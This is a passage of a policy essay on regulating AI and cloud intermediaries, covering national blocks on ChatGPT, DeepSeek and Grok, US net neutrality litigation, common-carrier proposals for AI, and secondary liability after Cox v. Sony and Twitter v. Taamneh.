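The 50 per cent drop is small in absolute terms. Only about 2.4 per cent of these programmers published a release on an average day, so with just under a thousand affiliated Italians in the sample, the drop amounts to about a dozen people a day. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

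A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users. It added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban's start. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or task. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they were no longer struggling with faulty code from ChatGPT.

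*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, Italians produced 6.4 per cent less code and took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less. Software takes weeks to write and test, so a four-day study could easily miss a loss of this size, and the longer study is probably the better guide.

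The studies are harder to reconcile on workarounds. Bonabi and colleagues argue that too few programmers used VPNs or switched to other AI tools to affect their results much, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that people evaded the ban quickly and easily. Both could be partly right if many people searched for a VPN but fewer kept using one, especially at companies that forbid them on work machines. Neither team could observe who was still using ChatGPT, so the share of Italians who evaded the ban is unknown.

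### DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which prevented new downloads there. People who had already installed the app could still use it, at least at first, and the website still worked.

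In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's urging, and resumed them in late April after making changes. Again, the website and existing copies of the app kept working. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving them to decide whether to remove it. App-store removal is much simpler and more precise than address blocking, since it involves only two companies and doesn't interfere with other websites. But it mainly affects people who haven't installed the app and won't use the website instead.

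In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia ordered blocks on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had made sexualised images of real women and children with it. The two orders came within a day of each other, and the Philippines soon followed. Carriers blocked Grok in all three countries but left the social network X open, although Grok is built into it. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and by early February all three countries had restored access. The blocks probably added to the pressure, but Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general also opened investigations that month, so it is impossible to say how much the blocks achieved alone.

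An AI company can also refuse customers based on who owns them, which a carrier can't do because it sees a customer's internet address but not its owners. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barred firms from using its services if companies based in China or certain other countries owned more than half of them, even if the firms operated elsewhere.

### Which aims can blocking serve?

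Blocking can make casual use less convenient. If a government wanted fewer teenagers to use an unsafe companion chatbot, a block would probably discourage many of them. But the British results suggest that most users of a blocked chatbot would switch to another one. To get the effect of the 53-site block, the government would have to block most of the close substitutes as well, and the ChatGPT ban suggests that this could disrupt ordinary work if people also used those services for it.

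Blocking can also put pressure on a company that wants to stay in the market. OpenAI made changes within a month, and xAI restricted Grok within days of the first blocks. The pressure is weaker if the company is willing to leave the market, as DeepSeek seemed to be in Italy, or can keep serving its users despite the block, as Telegram did in Russia.

Blocking is a poor way to stop determined users. A piracy block that cuts visits by 88 per cent is a success, because every lost visit helps a little. But a rule meant to keep AI help away from someone planning a biological attack can fail if one person gets through, and that person is much more motivated than someone who wants to watch a film. Even a perfect block on an AI service's own addresses would miss other companies' apps that send questions to the same model from their own servers. And a carrier can't block an open-weight model, whose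 trained parameters anyone can download, once it is running on someone's own computer.

A government that still wants to block an AI service should first order the company to restrict access, which the company can do without cutting off other sites. If the company refuses, the order to carriers should name the service's own domains instead of IP addresses, expire on a fixed date, and appear on a public list. The government should lift mistaken blocks at least as quickly as it imposes them. Italy justifies its 30-minute blocking deadline by the length of a football match, since a block is worthless once the match ends. A chatbot that breaks privacy law will still be online a week later, so a judge usually has time to review the evidence before a block is ordered.

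## What did the net neutrality disputes settle about a carrier's role?

The equipment that lets a carrier block a website on a court's order also lets it block or slow a competitor's website for its own benefit. Net neutrality rules forbid the second use, and in the United States companies, campaigners and the FCC have fought over them since 2007. The courts have mostly considered whether the FCC has the power to make the rules rather than whether the rules are a good idea.

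### Two legal categories

The FCC's power depends on how the law classifies broadband. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines a telecommunications service, roughly, as sending information the customer chooses to a place the customer chooses, without changing the information. A company that sells such a service to the public is a common carrier and must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, charge reasonable prices and avoid unreasonable discrimination. An information service, as in CALEA, is a service for storing, processing or retrieving information. The FCC has much less power over companies that offer an information service, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. It cannot treat them as common carriers.

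Broadband resembles both. A provider passes on its customers' emails and videos unchanged, but it usually also looks up website addresses for them and keeps copies of popular pages so they load faster. The FCC has repeatedly changed its mind about which part matters more.

| FCC action | Category it gave broadband | What it required | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 order against Comcast | Information service | Comcast to disclose how it manages traffic | Struck it down in 2010 |
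| 2010 rules | Information service | Disclosure, no blocking, no unreasonable discrimination | Kept only disclosure in 2014 |
| 2015 rules | Telecommunications service | Disclosure, no blocking, slowing or paid priority | Upheld them in 2016 |
| 2017 repeal | Information service | Disclosure only | Upheld the repeal in 2019, but not its ban on state rules |
| 2024 rules | Telecommunications service | The 2015 rules again | Suspended them in 2024 and struck them down in 2025 |

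### Comcast and Verizon

In 2007, Comcast customers discovered that the cable company was interfering with BitTorrent and similar programs, which let people send large files directly to one another. Comcast ended these connections by sending each computer a forged message that seemed to come from the other. Comcast said it did this to manage scarce capacity, but the FCC found that it had several ways to manage traffic without singling out one kind of program. Comcast had already agreed to change its method, so the FCC only ordered it to disclose the details.

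In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010), the D.C. Circuit ruled for Comcast without deciding whether the company had treated its customers fairly. The FCC admitted that it had no express power over an internet provider's traffic management, so it relied on a clause that lets it take any action necessary to carry out its functions. The court held that the FCC could use this clause only to support a specific responsibility that Congress had given it, and that general statements of policy in a statute don't create such a responsibility.

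The FCC then wrote general rules and found a better legal basis for them, section 706 of the 1996 act, which concerns the spread of broadband. In *Verizon v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted that section 706 gave the FCC general authority to act. It also accepted the FCC's economic argument that an open network attracts new services, which attract users, whose demand pays for better networks. But the court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because they amounted to common-carrier duties, and the FCC had chosen in 2002 to classify broadband providers as something else.

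### Three reversals

In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband from an information service to a telecommunications service. The D.C. Circuit upheld the change the next year, finding good support for the FCC's view of what consumers think they are buying (Justia's *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2016)). After Donald Trump became president, the FCC reversed the classification. The same court upheld the reversal, accepting that DNS lookup and caching made broadband an information service (Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019)). In both decisions the court deferred to the FCC under the *Chevron* doctrine.

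In April 2024 the FCC restored the 2015 rules. Two months later the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, so the next court had to find the best reading of the statute for itself. A three-judge Sixth Circuit panel held in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that broadband is an information service because providers offer customers the capability to retrieve and use information from websites.

The Sixth Circuit presented this as a return to the view the FCC had held consistently for almost 20 years after 1996. But the D.C. Circuit's *Verizon* opinion recounts that the FCC classified broadband over telephone lines as a telecommunications service in 1998 and reversed this only in 2005. The statute is also less plain than the Sixth Circuit suggested. Judge Sri Srinivasan pointed out in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2017) that Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues thought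 in 2005 that the statute permitted only the opposite conclusion for cable broadband. Telephones also let callers retrieve information, such as a recorded weather forecast, and telephone companies are still considered common carriers.

Still, the ruling stands. The Sixth Circuit refused a rehearing in March 2025, and in August the public-interest groups that had defended the rules decided not to go to the Supreme Court, though they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong" (Law360's *In re*). Congress could end the argument by classifying broadband in statute, but none of the bills to do so, introduced in several Congresses, has passed.

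### States and the European Union

In its 2017 repeal, the FCC also tried to stop states from writing their own rules. The D.C. Circuit rejected that part in 2019 because the FCC had shown no legal authority for it. California had meanwhile passed SB 822, which forbids providers to block lawful content, slow traffic because of its content, or sell priority (Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law, Shifts Focus to FCC* (2022)). Industry groups challenged the law and lost, because the FCC had given up most of its power to overrule the states when it put broadband in a category it can barely regulate. Judge Mary Schroeder wrote, "Only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority" (Communications Daily's *9th Circuit* (2022)).

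The federal government has since tried using grant conditions instead. Under terms that the Trump administration updated in late 2025, states that accept grants from a federal broadband programme must stop enforcing net neutrality rules and rules that influence broadband prices. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 3 November that California would take $1.4 billion, enough to connect 270,000 people, while contesting those terms. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* puts the state's allocation at $1.8 billion. California maintains that it can accept the money and keep enforcing its law. Public Knowledge, a campaign group that favours net neutrality, estimated that complying with the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040. At the end of 2026, no federal rule prohibits blocking or slowing traffic.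 Several states have such a rule, but the strongest of these is in dispute.

The European Union avoided the classification problem by putting its neutrality rule in legislation, so no provider could argue, as Comcast had, that the regulator lacked the power to make it. The Open Internet Regulation, which has applied since April 2016, requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. They may block or slow particular traffic only to comply with the law, protect the network's security or deal with congestion. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found that the Hungarian arm of Telenor had acted unlawfully under the regulation by slowing most traffic once customers had used up their data allowance while keeping favoured apps at full speed.

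### Rules that rest on disputed authority

America's strongest federal neutrality rules were in force for only about three years, from 2015 to 2018, and the 2024 rules never took effect. Each reversal followed a change of president. A provider that expects a rule to disappear has a strong reason to delay compliance and spend the money on legal challenges instead.

An AI regulator could easily repeat this. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The net neutrality cases suggest such a standard would be vulnerable in court. Training a model in a data centre isn't obviously communication, and a chatbot that people use over the internet looks like an information service. The FCC would have to point to a statute that gives it power over AI developers, and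 a court would no longer defer to its reading of that statute.

Disclosure rules outlasted the bans on blocking in 2014 and again in 2019, partly because telling customers how a service works doesn't oblige a company to serve anyone. That is mildly encouraging for AI laws based on transparency. It matters more that the California and New York legislatures themselves defined which developers SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Congress or a court can still displace those laws, but a new regulator can't undo them by reclassifying developers.

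### Carrying, blocking and tapping at the same time

A duty to carry all lawful traffic is usually compatible with a duty to help the police. A wiretap copies the suspect's traffic but doesn't block or slow it. Court-ordered blocking is compatible too, because neutrality rules protect only lawful content. The FCC's 2010 rules left providers' obligations to law enforcement intact. They also allowed "reasonable network management", which covered security, congestion and traffic that users didn't want.

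Conflicts arise when nobody has ruled on whether the material is lawful. The 2010 rules let providers make reasonable efforts against copyright infringement and other unlawful activity, so a provider could act on its own judgement, which might be wrong. European law is stricter and generally requires a statute or an official order before a provider blocks content. This caused trouble for British internet providers, which had long offered family filters that block pornography, most of it legal for adults. In 2017 Parliament therefore passed a clause confirming that providers could filter it if the customer's contract allowed this.

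Overblocking conflicts with a carrier's duty to carry lawful traffic, even when the carrier is following an order. If a pirate site shares an IP address with a hundred shops, blocking that address also blocks the shops. Neutrality rules generally excuse the carrier because it was obeying the law, so the shops need a remedy in the blocking law itself. Italy's blocking law provides one, but it is slow.

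Classification also allowed the US government to require providers to assist police without giving customers the protections that telephone companies owed. On 5 August 2005 the FCC voted to classify broadband over telephone lines as an information service, which freed providers from common-carrier duties. The same day, it voted to extend CALEA, the wiretap law, to broadband. It could do both because CALEA has its own definition of a carrier. The Sixth Circuit's 2025 decision concerned the Communications Act and did not change CALEA's requirements. American internet providers must therefore be able to tap a customer's connection, but no federal neutrality rule stops them from slowing services such as Netflix.

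The same could happen to cloud companies. A law that requires them to identify customers and cut off suspicious ones won't require them to treat customers fairly unless the legislature adds that duty.

### Common-carrier duties for AI

Narechania and Sitaraman, two American law professors, propose such duties in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that a few firms control the chips, cloud services and models that everybody else's AI products depend on. A cloud company that also sells its own models could charge rival developers more, serve them later or copy their products.

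Under the proposal, chip designers and manufacturers might have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud companies would accept any customer and publish uniform prices. Companies that offer a model through a programming interface would let app developers use and adapt it on equal terms.

Narechania and Sitaraman would rather go further and separate the cloud business from the AI model business. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that a railway couldn't favour its own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule would stop a cloud company from selling its own AI models. They think this would be easier to enforce, because a regulator can easily see whether a company owns a model business but has to examine thousands of decisions to see whether it treats rivals fairly. Rivals may also be afraid to complain about a company they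 depend on. But separation wouldn't be enough, since an independent cloud company could still favour some customers over others.

The argument relies mostly on market structure and the history of railways and telephones. Its examples from computing, such as Amazon's launch of a database service to compete with the open-source MongoDB, show a cloud company competing with other developers' software, not refusing to serve those developers. It makes a good case that cloud companies have the means and motive to discriminate, and a weaker one that they often do. Separation would also be expensive for a company like Google, which designs its chips, data centres and models to work together.

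### Safety refusals

AI companies are expected to screen requests and refuse dangerous ones, which telephone companies don't do with calls. A duty to serve all comers might prevent this screening. Limiting the duty to lawful uses, as net neutrality does, would not solve the problem, because it may be legal to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and a responsible AI company should be free to refuse such a request.

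A non-discrimination rule could allow a company to refuse all customers help with dangerous virology, as long as the refusal also covered its own products. The company couldn't cite safety to cut off a start-up while its own app answered the same questions. Refusals based on who the customer is are harder to justify under such a rule. Anthropic's ban on firms with majority Chinese ownership is a published rule that applies to every such firm, yet a strict common-carrier law would probably forbid it unless the legislature made an exception.

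### Capacity limits

Comcast's defence would be more persuasive for AI, because processors are expensive and demand can far exceed supply. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips to rent and three developers order 120,000, 100,000 and 30,000. If it gives each the same share of its order, they get 48,000, 40,000 and 12,000. The smallest developer may then be unable to train its model, and next time all three will order more than they need. If the company raises the price until demand falls, the chips go to the developers that can pay the most. If it serves customers in order of arrival, it favours whoever signed a long contract first. Each method is neutral in some sense, so a regulator would have to choose one or let the company choose and publish its choice.

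It can also be hard to tell whether a company limits a customer's access because it lacks capacity or because the customer is tied to a rival. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Both explanations are plausible, and an ordinary company is generally free to act on either. A common carrier could rely only on the shortage, and would have to show that it had treated other customers the same way.

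### The provider's own speech

American companies might also object that the First Amendment protects their choice of what to carry. Only one provider, a Texas company called Alamo Broadband with about 1,000 customers, made this argument in the challenge to the 2015 rules. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, then on the D.C. Circuit, agreed with it, relying on Supreme Court decisions that treat a cable company's choice of channels as protected speech.

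Srinivasan replied that a cable company openly selects its channels, whereas an internet provider promises access to everything. The Constitution doesn't entitle a company to make that promise and then secretly block a newspaper or slow down Netflix. By the same reasoning, a provider that clearly advertised a filtered service, such as one limited to family-friendly sites, would fall outside the 2015 rules. No provider in the case wanted to do this. Srinivasan suggested that such a provider would struggle to attract customers and might lose the protection from copyright liability that the law gives companies that merely pass data along.

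This distinction works well for AI. A company that rents out processors doesn't claim to select or edit what its customers compute, so it would have a weak speech argument against a duty to serve them. A chatbot company edits openly, since it trains its model to answer in a certain way, publishes rules about what the model will refuse, and sells the result as its own product. Forcing the company to produce answers it objects to would raise a serious constitutional problem. The problem is more serious because the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social network's choices about what to include in its feed are protected speech. A duty to offer equal access to the model, with its usual refusals, would be much easier to defend than a duty to answer every lawful question.

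### The power to police customers

Comcast had a legitimate reason to manage traffic, but it used its discretion against one kind of program. A cloud company with a legal duty to look for dangerous AI development would have similar discretion over its customers. It could examine a rival developer more closely than its own research division, ask the rival for more documents, or suspend the rival's training run as suspicious a month before launch. Even if the regulator later cleared the rival, the rival might already have lost the market because of the delay.

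The rival might never find out why. Srinivasan noted that a customer whose film keeps stopping will probably blame Netflix rather than the internet provider. A developer whose processors arrive late or whose identity check takes too long would also have trouble identifying the cause, and moving a large training run to another cloud is much harder than changing internet providers.

A law that asks cloud companies to police their customers should therefore require them to give written reasons to any customer they suspend, unless a court orders secrecy. They should also have to send the regulator the evidence at once, and restore service if the regulator doesn't confirm the suspension within, say, two days. The regulator should compare how often each company checks and suspends its own developers, developers it has invested in, and their competitors. Staff who handle the checks will learn when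 a rival is training a model and on how many chips, so the law should bar them from sharing this with colleagues who build or sell models.

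## When is an intermediary liable for what its customers do?

If a cloud company keeps serving a customer that harms people, the victims may sue both. Their claim against the company often relies on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong.

*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two forms of secondary liability in American copyright law. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and had the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it didn't know about the infringement. Courts have applied this to a venue owner whose performers played songs without permission. A company is contributorily liable if it intentionally induces or encourages someone else's infringement. Outside copyright, the nearest equivalent is aiding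 and abetting. A victim can also sue a company for its own negligence, such as supplying something to a person it should have known was dangerous.

### Safe harbours in the United States and Europe

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives intermediaries a safe harbour from copyright claims over what their customers do. To qualify, a carrier must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably implement it. A company that stores users' files must also register an agent to receive complaints, and remove infringing files when copyright holders report them. The scheme is optional, so a company that doesn't meet the conditions loses this defence but can still argue that it did nothing wrong.

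Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most other claims about what users post, though not from those involving federal crimes or intellectual property. It forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about it. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to clarify the limits of this protection (Paul, Weiss 2023). The limits matter for AI because a chatbot's answer isn't clearly somebody else's information. The user supplies the question, but the company's own model generates the answer, so Section 230 probably doesn't protect the company.

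The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers illegal content of every kind. It distinguishes three roles:

- A conduit, such as an internet provider, is not liable for what it carries if it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the content.
- A cache, which holds temporary copies, must delete a copy quickly once it learns that the original is gone or that a court has ordered its removal.
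- A host stores material for users. It loses its protection if it knows that something is illegal and doesn't act quickly to remove it.

The act also bars EU governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what these companies carry or store. A court can still order a company to remove a specific file. A company that searches for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith keeps its protection, but must act on what it finds.

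### Cox v. Sony

The leading American case on a carrier's liability for its customers is now the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to find people sharing their songs. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying the internet address used. Cox sent subscribers warnings, then suspended service until they responded, and after 13 notices could terminate the account. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

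Cox couldn't use the safe harbour, because a court had already found that it lacked a reasonable termination policy. A jury found it vicariously and contributorily liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 a work. An appeals court rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so earned nothing extra from piracy. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving customers it knew would infringe, but ordered a new calculation of damages.

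On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling too. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion for seven of them. Under that opinion, a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, and a copyright holder can prove this in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did by promoting its software to pirates, or that the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony had won under the second test in 1984, when film studios sued it over its Betamax video recorder.

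A company is therefore not liable merely for knowing that its customers infringe copyright and failing to stop them. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that this rule seems to end the older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

The music companies objected that the DMCA's safe harbour would have no effect if carriers faced no liability for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates only defences, and that under the statute, failing to qualify for one doesn't count against a company.

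Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". A carrier could now safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that a more scrupulous carrier cut him off after years of piracy. Thomas may be right about the statute, but he doesn't answer her practical point that a carrier now has little financial reason to warn or suspend anyone.

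Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted the infringement, and she would have found it not liable because it didn't know who was infringing. A notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it, and some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own. This reasoning would help a cloud company much less if it had verified its customer's identity and received a specific warning about that customer's project.

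### Terrorists and gun dealers

Sotomayor took her test partly from the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The case arose from a 2017 attack in which a man acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, arguing that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group.

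The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS much like any other user. The family didn't allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. Courts consider both how much a company knew and how much it helped, so a company that knew more may be liable even if it helped less.

The Court also addressed whether a company must drop a customer who breaks the law. The family had identified no such duty for communications providers. The Court held that even if one existed, failing to act would not have amounted to aiding this attack, because the companies' connection to it was too distant.

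In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some such sales happened, but they sold through distributors, and Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers made them. A chip maker that sells through resellers could make a similar argument, at least until someone tells it which reseller is supplying a banned buyer.

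### What Cox leaves open

Lower courts have already found limits to *Cox*. In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar in California let several authors pursue a contributory infringement claim against Nvidia. They allege that its toolkit for building language models came with scripts for downloading the Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, but Tigar considered the scripts separately and wrote that they allegedly had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*). He dismissed the vicarious infringement claim because the authors hadn't adequately alleged that Nvidia could control its users or profited directly from their infringement (Loeb & Loeb, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, 2026).

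Six days after *Cox*, another California court let a photographer's claims against X proceed. He said that X had ignored more than 100 takedown notices, and the court contrasted this with Cox's efforts to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that companies that ignore specific notices may still be liable. That may be too confident, because the Supreme Court held that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough for contributory liability. In both cases the judges had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes that the company did anything wrong.

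*Cox* is also only a copyright case, so it doesn't decide whether a company was negligent, broke export controls or violated an AI statute. Its reach is uncertain even within the DMCA. In a pending case about tools that defeat copy protection, the parties disagree about whether *Cox* applies, according to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*.

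Export controls use a different test. American rules forbid a company from selling or servicing a controlled item if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. A chip seller that merely knew what its customer was doing could therefore be liable under the export rules even if it would not be liable under *Cox*.

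### A carrier, a cloud company and a model host

Suppose a group trains a model to help thieves break into bank accounts. A carrier moves the group's traffic, a cloud company rents it processors, and a website hosts the finished model for anyone to download. The table gives each company's likely legal position if somebody sues it.

| | Carrier | Cloud company | Model host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim | Safe unless it encourages infringement | Probably the same for ordinary rentals | May be liable for files it distributes itself, unless a safe harbour applies |
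| Aiding and abetting | Very unlikely | Possible if it knows the aim and gives special help | Possible if it knowingly promotes a criminal tool |
| Negligence | Very unlikely | Open | Open, and Section 230 may bar the claim |
| EU safe harbour | Protected as a conduit | Protected as a host for stored files, unclear for processing | Protected as a host until it knows of illegal content |

The law on carriers' liability is close to settled. In *Taamneh*, Justice Thomas wrote that internet and mobile providers are not generally culpable "merely for providing their services to the public writ large", even if customers use their phones to arrange drug deals (First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*). A carrier must still obey a valid blocking order, and a legislature could impose new duties on it.

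The cloud company's position is less certain. If it rents out standard processors on standard terms and knows nothing about the project, *Taamneh* should protect it. The risk grows if its engineers speed up the group's training after learning what the model is for. Crowell & Moring's *SCOTUS Rejects Claims That Twitter, Google and Others Aided and Abetted International* advises companies to consider whether they tailor services to particular customers, and large AI developers often need tailored help.

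A negligence claim against the cloud company is harder to predict. American courts seldom hold a business responsible for a stranger's crimes, but they can hold someone liable for lending a car to a driver who is obviously drunk. It is unclear whether they would treat renting processors to an openly criminal project the same way. Section 230 might not protect the company, because the victims' complaint would be about the computing power it supplied, not anything it published. The EU safe harbour raises a similar problem, because it protects a host for information it stores, and training a model involves much more than storage.

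Model hosts are especially hard to classify. Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied three such sites, including Hugging Face, called them "one of the trickiest platform governance challenges seen to date". A model can contain content, as a video file does, but it can also be a tool with many uses.

The law is clearest when the host distributes a file that itself infringes copyright. EVOX, which photographs cars, sued Hugging Face in July 2026 over a dataset of 8,144 car images, including 225 of EVOX's. In its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), EVOX alleges that Hugging Face distributed the dataset more than 5,000 times before first registering a DMCA agent on 17 April 2025. If that is true, the DMCA safe harbour probably won't cover those downloads. *Cox* is also little help to Hugging Face, because EVOX accuses the company of copying and distributing the photographs itself.

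Statutory damages run from $750 to $150,000 per work, so Hugging Face could owe between $168,750 and $33.75 million if a court counted each photograph separately. The court clerk entered a default against Hugging Face after it failed to answer the complaint (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions secures default in copyright suit v. Hugging Face* (2026)). The default is a procedural step, not a ruling that Hugging Face broke the law.

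Courts disagree about whether a model can itself be an illegal copy. In November 2025 the English High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI committed secondary infringement by importing and distributing its image generator, Stable Diffusion (Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the judge reasoned that a model trained on images is not a copy of them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A host might therefore infringe copyright in Munich by offering a model file that it could lawfully offer in London.

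A complaint can also expose a host to liability. When journalists sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed only some of them (Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). In the EU, a host counts as knowing about illegal content once a complaint makes the illegality obvious, so Hugging Face would risk liability for any illegal model it left up. In the United States, Section 230 might still protect the host if a court treats the model as information that somebody else provided.

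### New duties for AI hosts

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires certain platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, that were published without the subject's consent. Since May 2026, they have had to do so within 48 hours of a valid request. The act exempts internet access providers. It covers images, so it doesn't clearly require a host to remove a model that can make them.

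The act may have affected model hosts anyway. Civitai, a model-sharing site, cited it and the EU's AI Act when it banned models of real people, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, and the two explanations may both be true. It also reports that after the ban, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

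California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, applies to companies further from the user. If a company provides a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running, and continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does, the law presumes that the company is unlawfully assisting the site. This could include a cloud company. AB 621 can thus make a company liable for knowingly continuing its service, which was not enough for liability in *Cox*.

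Other legislators have targeted the tools themselves. Minnesota has banned "nudify" apps, which create explicit deepfakes (Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026)). The EU was moving towards a similar ban when Engadget published *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

Lawsuits are also testing how far a developer is responsible for AI output. Three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that people had used its image models to make sexual abuse images of them. In July 2026 two more plaintiffs joined and the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, alleges that Stability trained early versions of its open-weight models on a dataset known to contain sexual abuse images. That claim may be easier to win than one holding Stability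 responsible for whatever strangers do with a downloaded model, because it concerns Stability's own conduct.

### How a monitoring duty changes liability

If a law required cloud companies to look for dangerous training runs, they would learn more about their customers, which could make them easier to sue. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that a bank might still be liable for aiding terrorists after *Taamneh*, because banks know more about their customers than social networks know about their users. A cloud company that has to verify identities and investigate large training runs would be closer to the bank's position.

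The duty would also give courts a standard of care. A victim alleging negligence must now show what a reasonable cloud company would have done. If a statute required a review of every training run above a certain size, the victim could point to a review that the company skipped. Many American courts treat breach of a safety statute as negligence, or as evidence of it, when the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. *Taamneh* would not bar this approach, because it concerned aiding and abetting.

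Companies would probably respond by refusing too many customers. Suppose a customer would bring a cloud company $100,000 in profit but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster for which the company would owe $500 million. The company refuses the customer because the expected liability of $500,000 exceeds the profit. If the customer's work would have been worth $2 million to the customer and its users, society loses more from the refusal than it avoids in expected harm. The company ignores most of that $2 million because it goes to other people.

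The Take It Down Act has the same flaw. A platform can face penalties for leaving up an image it should have removed, but it is immune from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith.

A law that makes companies liable only for what they know rewards them for not looking. A cloud company could adopt confidential computing partly to avoid learning what its customers do. The Digital Services Act's protection for voluntary searches reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because a company that finds something illegal still has to act on it.

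### Should the company that can prevent harm cheaply pay for it?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. On this view, a cloud company that could have prevented a $500 million loss with a check costing $10,000 should not be exempt from liability. The victims could not have prevented the loss, and the customer who caused it may be bankrupt or abroad.

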